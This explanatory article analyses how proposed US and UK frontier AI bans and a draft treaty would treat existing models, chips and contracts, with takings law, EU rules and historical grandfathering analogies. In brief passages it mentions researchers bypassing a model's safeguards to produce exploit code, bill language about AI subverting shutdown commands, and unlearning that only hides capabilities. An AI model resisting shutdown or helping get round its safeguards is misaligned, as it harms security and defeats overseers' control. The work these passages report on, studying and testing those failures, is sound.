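# Grandfathering, compensation and takings claims when a country bans frontier AI development

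## What would a frontier AI ban do to models, data centres and contracts that already exist?

A frontier AI ban is a law that forbids building, and sometimes running or keeping, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier models. Legislators introduced a bill for such a ban in the US Congress and another in the UK Parliament in September 2026. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft international agreement with the same aim in November 2025. None of the three proposals is law.

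Companies have already trained frontier models and sold access to them, filled data centres with chips, and signed contracts for computing power years ahead. A legislature that bans frontier AI development could exempt what lawfully existed before the ban, temporarily or permanently, which lawyers call grandfathering. Congress did this in 1986, when it banned new machine guns for civilians but let owners keep the ones they already lawfully had. Or the legislature could require existing models to be withdrawn too, in which case it would also have to decide whether the owners or the taxpayers bear the loss.

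### The power to ban and the duty to pay

In the United States, the argument for compensation starts with the Fifth Amendment, which says the government may not take private property "for public use, without just compensation". If the government takes a farmer's field to build a road, for example, it must pay the field's market value. A rule can also count as a taking, called a regulatory taking, if it leaves the owner in possession of the property but severely restricts its use. Most regulation falls well short of that, and the legal tests are hard for owners to meet. No court has ruled on whether a ban on AI models would be a taking.

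If a ban did take property, a court would usually award the owner compensation rather than strike the ban down. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for a public use as long as it pays. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over a pesticide maker's confidential data, the Supreme Court held that an owner cannot stop such a taking by injunction if it can sue for compensation afterwards, and the Court repeated the point in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). There is an exception for laws whose whole effect is to make a company hand over money, because it would be pointless to let the law stand and then refund the same sum, as four justices reasoned in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998). An AI ban is not that kind of law. A company could still challenge the ban on other constitutional grounds, such as free speech, and a win there might well stop it.

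Owners with large claims against the federal government take them to the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act of 1887, and have six years to file. The Treasury pays the judgments out of a standing appropriation. Owners can therefore win compensation under the Constitution even if a federal ban has no compensation clause. A clause matters when Congress wants to pay more than the Constitution requires, pay sooner, or fix the formula in advance.

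Compensation is otherwise the property's market value on the date of the taking, which measures the owner's loss, not the public's gain. That rule is manageable for a field, but the choice of date could change the compensation for an AI model by billions if its maker will replace it within two years.

Britain has no written constitutional clause equivalent to the US Takings Clause. Parliament can take property by statute, subject to human rights law, so it matters more when a British bill doesn't mention compensation than when an American one doesn't.

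### What the American bill would do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. The two parts treat existing models differently.

The permanent ban depends on a definition of superintelligence that seems to have changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also included systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced bill's first test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks.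 The difference is large for owners of existing models, because many people would argue that the best models of late 2026 already match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The summary's "easily modified" test would also cover models that fall short as sold but improve a great deal once a customer connects them to tools.

A separate provision covers possession. Del Schlangen reported in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026 that the bill's text bars any person from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. The first is a capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Schlangen opposes the bill and argues that this covers models companies already sell. The sponsors strengthened that argument when they announced the bill. They wrote that today's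 models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. Schlangen's reading of the wording looks right. Someone would still have to decide how much automation is enough, but an owner could not safely assume that its current flagship model was legal.

If possession is an offence, a company that takes a model off the market is still in breach if it keeps the model weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model), even on a disconnected drive. So is a cloud provider that stores them for a customer, and the word "fund" may also cover investors and lenders. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

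Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations), the same number the European Union's AI Act uses to presume that a model poses systemic risk. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. From then on, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Because this requirement covers selling, even a model trained years before the bill became law could stay on the market only if its seller had a charter. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise describes a pause on development followed by federal approval before deployment. It is unclear from either account whether a model already on sale could stay on sale during the pause itself.

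In their summary, Sanders and Casar list no exemption for existing models and no payment to owners, but they give the new department two tasks that bear on systems already built. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to subvert shutdown commands, which would leave the owner with a working but less capable model. It would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence, which would leave the owner with nothing. The summary has no provision for chips or buildings, so their owners would presumably keep them but lose the most profitable way of using them.

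Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and any bill that has not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next. Casar has already spoken of a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at AI that improves AI. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493, so a later bill may reuse its terms even if it fails.

### What the British bill would do

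The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It is a private member's bill, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that these rarely become law.

ControlAI's published draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by what a system can do and sets no computing threshold. Under section 3, a system is superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom through its ability to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Training records will not show whether a model meets this definition, so somebody has to test it and make a judgement. A company might learn the result only after paying to train the model.

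Developing such a system, deliberately or recklessly, would be an offence, as would intentionally deploying or operating one, but merely possessing one would not. A company with an existing model covered by the ban would have three months from royal assent to switch it off, though it could keep the weights in storage. Each day of operation after that deadline would be a new offence. The territorial clause exempts activity carried out wholly outside the UK. Activity counts as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in the UK, and the offence then extends to anyone who directs it, even from abroad. A developer that trains and runs its models in America would be largely beyond the Act's reach, whatever happened to its British customers.

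Owners can lose more than the use of a model in two ways, and compensation law is likely to treat them very differently. On conviction, a court must order the forfeiture of everything relevant to the offence that was used in, or resulted from, developing or running the system, including weights, training data, hardware and backup copies. It must then order their destruction unless investigators need them. This forfeiture is a punishment, and few legal systems compensate people for property they forfeit as criminals. But section 29 also lets the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction to a company that has broken no rule, on a reasonable belief that a listed skill of its AI system, such as hacking, is approaching a level that endangers national security. The direction can stop the use of named systems and equipment for up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it repeatedly. Before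 doing so, the Home Secretary must consider proportionality and the effect on the company's lawful activities.

ControlAI's draft gives an innocent owner no protection beyond that duty to consider. It contains no exemption for existing systems and no clause providing for payment.

### What the draft agreement would do

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would regulate computing power far more than the abilities of finished models. Governments that joined would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's figure, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The researchers intend current AI applications to stay available. The existing property most affected would be chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be in a facility that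 inspectors can monitor, and an appendix covers ways to find existing chips.

S. 5493 makes it risky to hold certain weights, the British bill lets a company keep any system that stays switched off, and the MIRI draft focuses on who holds hardware and where. An agreement like the MIRI draft binds governments, so an owner who had to move a cluster or stop training on it would seek any compensation under its own country's law.

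### What owners stand to lose

Model weights cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy, and their value depends on secrecy. That makes *Monsanto* relevant again, because the Supreme Court accepted in that case that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A ban on possession would leave weights with no lawful buyer and no resale value. The subscriptions, licences and customer software built on them would also be lost.

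Chips would keep some value after a ban, because the processors that train a frontier model can also run weather forecasts or narrow AI systems, but they would be worth less than their owners hope if every frontier company sold at once. Buildings would keep more of their value, at least where the power supply and cooling suit other computing work. (A separate Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), would halt the construction of new data centres.) Contracts for electricity and compute (chips and data-centre capacity) are liabilities as well as assets, since a buyer may owe the money even if it can no longer use what it bought. Companies could also lose goodwill, the value of their name and customer relationships. When the federal government takes land for a project, courts generally refuse to compensate the owner for the business goodwill lost with it.

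Early in 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200bn of capital spending that year, Alphabet $175bn to $185bn, and Meta $115bn to $135bn. These totals included spending on things other than AI, but AI was the main reason they had grown. Commitments to buy compute had reached a similar scale by late 2025. In October Microsoft announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250bn of its cloud services. In November OpenAI agreed to buy $38bn of capacity from Amazon over seven years, and Anthropic committed to buy $30bn of capacity from Microsoft.

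Adding all these figures together would overstate the cost of a ban. Owners would put much of the equipment to other uses, and some of the money is counted twice, once as the developer's commitment to pay a cloud company and again as that company's spending on the chips those payments will fund. For example, a ban would cause only one loss on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, though both companies might well sue over it. Microsoft would bear that loss if the ban released OpenAI from the contract, and OpenAI would bear it otherwise.

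### An invented firm

The arithmetic here uses an invented company with invented figures. The company develops frontier models and also sells tool AI, meaning narrow or limited systems that would remain legal under a frontier ban.

| The example firm (invented) | |
|---|---|
| Value of the whole firm | $200bn |
| Part that rests on frontier products | $150bn |
| Part that rests on tool AI | $50bn |
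| What its chips cost | $20bn |
| What the chips would resell for after a ban | $8bn |
| Amount still owed under a compute contract | $30bn |
| Training cost of its newest model | $4bn |
| Commercial life of that model | 18 months |

A ban that ended the frontier business would remove $150bn, or 75%, of the firm's $200bn value. The $12bn the firm would lose if it sold its chips should not be added to that, because investors' $150bn valuation of the business already reflects what they expect the chips and models to earn. Claiming for both the business and the equipment would count some of the same loss twice.

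This assumes the $50bn is the value of the tool AI business before subtracting the compute contract. If the firm has to keep paying for the contract and tool AI needs none of that capacity, subtracting the $30bn leaves $20bn, plus whatever the chips sell for. Whether the contract has an exit clause for changes in the law could therefore matter more to shareholders than the fate of any single model.

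The newest model loses value each month even without a ban. If the firm writes off the model's $4bn training cost evenly over 18 months, that is about $222m a month. A ban that forced the model out of service six months after launch would leave roughly $2.7bn unrecovered. If the ban instead let the firm keep selling the model for another year, the firm would recover the full cost by this simple calculation.

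## Should models already in use be exempted or withdrawn?

Letting the example firm sell its newest model for another year would spare it a loss but expose the public to the model's risks during that time. A legislature can treat a model that predates a ban in at least five ways.

| Treatment | What users lose | What risk remains | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Nothing at first, and later the better models that would have replaced it | Everything the model can do now, plus whatever its owner or customers add | Confirm that the model existed before the cut-off date |
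| Exemption with a freeze on further training | Updates and some repairs | Present abilities, plus gains from new tools and more computing | Compare the weights with a registered fingerprint, and look for training runs |
| Phase-out by a set date | The model, after some time to find a substitute | The full risk until that date, then theft or secret use of stored copies | Test whether the service has stopped, and inspect the servers |
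| Removal of dangerous capabilities | Legitimate work that resembles the dangerous kind | Abilities that testers missed or that someone can restore | Test the model repeatedly, including after attempts to retrain it |
| Destruction of the weights | The model for good, along with any chance to study it | Copies that nobody declared | Watch the deletion and audit the storage |

Permanent exemption makes most sense if lawmakers fear only future models. S. 5493 seems to reflect a different view, since its possession clause may cover models already on sale. An exemption also needs a cut-off date, and companies may rush to finish models before it.

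A phase-out mainly gives customers time to move, but it also helps the owner. If the example firm's model were six months old when the ban passed, another six months of sales would halve the $2.7bn of unrecovered training cost, provided customers didn't leave as soon as they learned the withdrawal date.

Destruction is the only one of the five that nobody can reverse. If a court struck the ban down a year later, the example firm would have to spend another $4bn to get its model back. But stored weights are worth stealing, and an owner who expects the ban to lapse has good reason to keep spare copies. An official can watch a company delete one copy but can't prove that no others exist.

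Only part of the freeze is easy to check. A computer can turn a file of weights into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. A matching fingerprint proves that the registered file is intact, but not that the company is using it to serve customers. To check that, an inspector would have to examine the servers, or run some customers' requests through the registered weights and compare the answers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed having AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights they are working on, so that inspectors could later reconstruct what a company had trained.

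### How an exempt model can become more capable

Existing models could become more capable even under a perfectly enforced freeze on training new ones. An owner can fine-tune a model, which changes its weights by training it a little further on new examples. Two other methods leave the weights unchanged. The owner or a customer can connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and anyone who runs the model can give it more computing power for each task, so that it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best one.

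Improving a trained model without expensive retraining can produce large gains. Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement on a test as each technique they examined. For most techniques, it was more than five times the original amount, and for some it was more than 20 times. The techniques typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

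Those estimates come from older models and vary from task to task, but they are a problem for any law that relies on a computing threshold. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would fall below the 10^25 line that Stan reports for the American pause. If it were then improved on a task by the equivalent of five times its training compute, it would perform that task like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations.

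Computing power used at run time can matter as much. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, reported that OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of the puzzles on a limited budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

A legislature could extend the freeze to tools and run-time computing. But customers build many of these tools, and the model's owner may never see them. A strict freeze would also stop the owner from repairing faults. The law would therefore need a way to approve safety updates while refusing updates that make the model stronger, even though a single update could easily improve safety and make the model stronger.

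Removing dangerous capabilities has a similar weakness. The simplest method is to add filters that block certain requests and answers. Filters don't change the weights, so a thief who copied the weights would get the whole model. A more ambitious method, called unlearning, retrains the model and is meant to remove the knowledge or skill itself. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, 2024) tested this by retraining the altered models on some of the missing facts and then asking about others. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy, which suggests that the methods of the time had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. An inspector would therefore have to try to restore a capability before certifying that the owner had removed it.

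### Why nobody can recall open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a model released this way cannot be withdrawn in the ordinary sense. A downloaded copy works without an internet connection or an account, and its holder can duplicate it in minutes. The developer does not know everyone who has a copy and cannot switch the copies off.

In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to a model called LLaMA. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing the files.

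A ban could still reduce the use of open models by forbidding cloud companies to host them and businesses to sell products built on them. Most people would stop using a model that had become illegal and inconvenient, but the people who kept it would include those with the strongest reasons to want it. Withdrawing closed models when open ones can't be recalled also puts the heaviest loss on the companies best able to comply. If an open model of similar ability is already in circulation, withdrawing a closed one causes the same loss but improves safety less.

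### How the EU AI Act treats existing systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats existing systems differently depending on what they do. Its bans on practices such as social scoring and some kinds of harmful manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025, with no exemption for systems already in use.

The Act gave general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, a transition period. New models had to comply from 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The requirements mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, testing and security. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also exempt providers from retraining older models where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

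A two-year transition period amounts to a permanent exemption for models that are retired sooner than that. The example firm's model has a commercial life of 18 months, so if the firm had released it just before the August 2025 cut-off, it would have retired the model before the deadline.

The Act is more lenient towards existing high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Under the original text, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had proposed moving the cut-off for existing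 systems to match, which would give companies longer to put exempt systems on the market.

An exemption that ends with a "significant change" needs a definition of "significant". The Commission's guidelines address a related question for general-purpose models. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider once the modification takes a third of the computing used to train the original. A company could fine-tune a model extensively and add any number of tools without coming close to that threshold.

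### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The United States had a short, unplanned trial of withdrawing models already in use in June 2026. The AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later it switched both off for all customers worldwide.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the order to 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. It did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models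 stayed available.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. It tested eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all reproduced the exploit code. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but if it is right, the order removed very little danger, because customers could still use the other models.

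The Commerce Department used export control law, sending an "is-informed" letter, which is a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation covering exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. According to the Miami Herald, the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in the letter.

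Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the same difficulty. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no review was required.

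Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had lost its developers' main tool and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.* It dropped the suit once access returned, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

The department allowed Mythos 5 back for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who had represented Legion, points out that the government reserved the right to reimpose the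 controls and gave no criteria for doing so.

There is no sign that the government paid anyone. Anthropic mentioned no compensation in either of its statements, and Legion wanted the order cancelled, not damages. Anthropic itself offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026). In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic listed the episode among the government actions that could hurt its business and warned that similar ones could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

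Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the Amazon researchers' technique. It succeeds more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. This was a small version of capability removal, and some of the burden fell on ordinary programmers. The withdrawal was quick because Anthropic controlled every route to the model, kept the weights and could offer customers an older model. A permanent ban would meet far more resistance, and the substitutes might be illegal too.

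### Proposals for emergency shutdown

Legislators in the United States and Britain have tried to write rules for such emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July. The bill, which has not become law, would apply to AI systems whose training used more than $100m of computing, and to companies earning at least $500m a year from them.

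Those companies would have to keep the technical means to cut off users or shut a model down. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would also consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Lieu has complained that there is currently no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

The department could order a shutdown only after a defined incident, such as a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100m of damage. The Amazon report probably wouldn't have qualified, since the researchers were testing the model and nobody was harmed.

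After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights, and officials would verify the shutdown through audits, remote data or inspections. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying the order could cost the company $20m a day. The bill has no compensation clause.

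Before the Fable order, Alex Sobel had proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It would let ministers acquire the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, when an AI-related security failure poses a catastrophic risk. Unlike the American bill, it mentions compensation, which the High Court could order. But the right to apply to the court arises only when officials step in to close premises or switch systems off because they suspect an offence, so an operator that obeyed a shutdown direction at once would have no obvious claim.

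Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, pressed for similar powers in the House of Lords (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government refused in September 2026, and the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is also a fair objection to a national ban on possession or sale, although it is weaker for a country where the leading developers have their staff and servers.

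### The power plants that the Clean Air Act spared

The best-documented case of an exemption that outlived its purpose comes from American air pollution law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required federal emission standards for new industrial plants, including power stations. In 1977 Congress added new source review, which requires a company to get a permit before building a major plant and to equip the plant with modern pollution controls. Existing plants were exempt from both requirements, though they still had to meet state limits, which were often much looser.

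Congress had understandable reasons for exempting existing plants. Adding pollution controls to an old plant usually costs more than designing them into a new one, and owners had built the old plants under the old rules. Existing plants also had owners with lobbyists, which unbuilt plants lacked. Legislators expected the exemption to be temporary, because power stations wear out and companies would replace them with new ones that met the standards.

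Congress also tried to prevent owners from rebuilding exempt plants piece by piece by ending a plant's exemption if the owner modified it. The Clean Air Act defines a modification as a physical change, or a change in how the plant operates, that increases its emissions. In 1979 a federal appeals court in Washington wrote in *Alabama Power v. Costle* that Congress had not meant to give old plants "perpetual immunity".

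In practice the safeguard depended partly on what counted as routine, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not treat routine maintenance, repair and replacement as modification. Owners and regulators fought over the definition. In a leading case, Wisconsin Electric wanted to replace major parts of a coal plant with units dating from 1935 to 1950, so that it could run for roughly two more decades. The company called this routine, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 1990. In 2003 the EPA tried to help owners with a rule that would have treated many replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20% of the unit's value, but the courts struck it down in 2006.

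The other question was how to measure an increase in emissions. Duke Energy had renovated its coal plants so that they could run for more hours a year, and argued that emissions had not increased because each plant emitted no more per hour. The Supreme Court ruled in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007) that the EPA could count annual emissions instead. Regulators would face a similar question if the owner of an exempt AI model left its weights unchanged but ran it for ten times as long on each task.

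*Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) explains why the old plants lasted. The rules made new plants more expensive but exempted old ones, which gave owners a reason to keep repairing plants they would otherwise have closed. On this view, the modification rule was the main thing keeping the exemption temporary, and each loosening of it kept the dirtiest plants open longer.

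Robert Stavins (2006), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, generalises the point to any rule that is stricter for newer things. Such rules are often cheaper in the short run, but they slow the replacement of old equipment and so cost more in the long run. If people keep dirty equipment long enough, pollution can even end up higher than it would have been without regulation.

Emissions data from US power plants are consistent with this. *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants*, a 2012 report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that generating units that started up in or before 1978 produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010, but emitted 75% of the sulphur dioxide, 64% of the nitrogen oxides and 54% of the carbon dioxide. For the same amount of electricity, they released about 3.6 times as much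 sulphur dioxide as newer units.

Part of that gap comes from fuel rather than the exemption. The GAO found that coal supplied 93% of the older units' output, and coal is far dirtier than the natural gas that many newer units burn. Economic studies have also found less harm than the theory predicts. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue, 1993) found that stricter rules for new plants had made utilities' equipment older on average but had not significantly raised emissions. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) found that when the EPA enforced the modification rule more strictly, owners of vulnerable plants appeared to invest less in them, with no detectable effect on emissions. There is good evidence that exemption kept old plants running, but studies disagree on how much extra pollution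 resulted.

### Would exempt models last as long as exempt power plants?

An old power plant could compete for decades because its electricity was as good as anyone else's, but an old AI model normally loses its customers when a better one appears. This is why the example firm expects only 18 months of sales. If a law only added requirements for new frontier models, exempt models would probably lose most of their customers within a couple of years, so the exemption would do little lasting harm.

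A ban on new frontier models removes that competition. The exempt models would stay the most capable on the lawful market while the ban held, unless tool AI overtook them, though customers could still turn to illegal or foreign alternatives. Exempt power plants had a weaker version of this advantage, because the law made replacements more expensive but still allowed companies to build them. The machine guns that Congress exempted in 1986 are a closer parallel. They now sell for tens of thousands of dollars because nobody can add to the lawful civilian supply.

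The example firm's model could therefore still earn money in its fifth year, whereas without a ban the firm would have retired it in its second. That income would offset part of the firm's $150bn loss, and an exemption might be worth more to the firm than a modest payment. The income would also give the firm a strong reason to defend the exemption when it came up for review, and to use tools and extra computing to get as much as possible out of the model.

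An exempt model would be harder to contain than an exempt power plant. Weights don't wear out, so the owner would never need a major repair that triggered regulatory review. The company could also run the same model on ten times as many chips the next year, whereas a power plant has a maximum output. A rule copied from the Clean Air Act, triggered only by changes to the model, would miss that growth. A better rule would also apply when the company gave the model new tools, increased the computing used for each task or expanded the total scale of use, and it would end the exemption on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it.

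In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. The cap covered old plants as well as new ones, starting with the dirtiest. The equivalent for AI would be a single capability test for every model, old or new, with extra time for existing models.

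## Would companies rush to train models before a ban took effect?

A company could keep earning money from an exempt model for years under a ban, so it would have a reason to finish its next model before the cut-off date. Legislatures usually debate for months before passing a law, and companies can use that time to train models.

According to the economists Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, a landowner who expects a restriction acts early if the chance of being restricted, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the cost of acting early.

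Suppose the example firm could finish its next model before the cut-off by spending an extra $1bn, and an exempt model would earn it $10bn more during a ban than it could earn otherwise. Finishing early is worth the expense if the firm thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a ban with such an exemption, so even a bill that will probably fail could start a rush. If no ban follows, the firm still has a new model but has spent $1bn more on it than it needed to.

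### What owners did before earlier rules

Lueck and Michael studied the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pines. Under federal guidelines from 1985, a landowner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and losing the timber on 200 acres could cost up to $200,000. Owners without woodpeckers could avoid the rule by cutting down their pines before any birds arrived.

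The study followed 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. After controlling for the age, species and value of the trees, it estimated a 44.1% chance that an owner would harvest a 50-year-old stand with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance with 171 colonies. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years earlier. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably made large changes, while most made none.

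The effect was modest, perhaps because each owner faced only a small chance that woodpeckers would move in. Owners can react much more strongly when they know a rule is coming. When North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months.

The 1994 US ban on assault weapons is a closer parallel, because Congress exempted weapons made before 13 September 1994. Roth and Koper (1999) estimate in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* that manufacturers made about 204,000 of the main affected guns and their legal substitutes that year, up from an average of 91,000 a year from 1989 to 1993. Production of two brands of cheap pistol that the ban didn't cover fell by 35%, so a general boom in gun sales doesn't explain the increase.

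Prices of the banned guns rose by 50% or more while Congress debated, as dealers and collectors bet that the guns would become collectors' items. Prices fell sharply within months of the ban, because manufacturers had made too many and had also brought out legal guns that were almost the same. Exempt machine guns, which have no close legal substitute, stayed expensive. Exempt AI models could hold their value or lose it. If several companies each finished one, or if tool AI could do most of the same work, the models might earn far less than their owners had hoped. The gun makers' example suggests that companies might rush to train them anyway.

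Truck buyers also rushed to buy before stricter engine standards took effect in 2007. The industry expected the standards to add $7,000 to $10,000 to the price of a new truck. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017) compared monthly sales of heavy trucks with the sales expected from economic growth, oil prices and the season. Buyers bought roughly 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks than expected in each of the seven months before the standards took effect, or about 30% of an average month's sales. Sales were then below expectations by a similar amount for seven months. The study had no suitable comparison group, and its estimate of the monthly surge ranges from about 2,200 to 7,400 trucks depending on how many months are counted.

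Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier deadline. The consultancy ERM (2022) found no effect on truck manufacturing jobs around four sets of standards. This doesn't rule out a rush, because factories can meet a short burst of orders with overtime.

The truck rush mostly moved purchases earlier, so later sales fell. After a ban on frontier models, there would be no later drop to offset a rush, so each model that a company finished only because of the deadline would add to the number of lawful models, as the extra guns added to the number of lawful guns.

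### A rush that mostly failed to happen

The evidence from coal is more mixed. The Acid Rain Program, which capped power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions, was enacted in 1990 but did not begin until 1995. Some economists predict that a delay like this will backfire, because mine owners who expect to sell less coal later will sell more now, which will lower the price and lead power stations to burn more. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the "green paradox".

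*Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) tested the prediction by comparing the power stations that the cap would cover first with others that already faced federal limits. Coal prices on the open market did fall by about 9%, but the first group did not burn more coal overall, and the coal it bought became slightly cleaner. Only the stations that bought more than 40% of their coal on the open market increased their use, by roughly 14% to 17% relative to the rest of the group.

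In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers explain why cheap coal had so little effect. Many power stations had long-term fuel contracts, most were already running near capacity, and building more capacity takes years. In some states, regulators also had to approve each station's plan for complying with the cap, and those stations were more likely to switch to cleaner coal.

Truck makers faced a similar limit. Before the 2007 standards, the trade magazine Work Truck reported that manufacturers were already working close to full capacity, which experts expected to moderate the rush. Limits like this may prevent owners from hurrying even when they want to, which matters a great deal for AI.

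### What an AI company could bring forward

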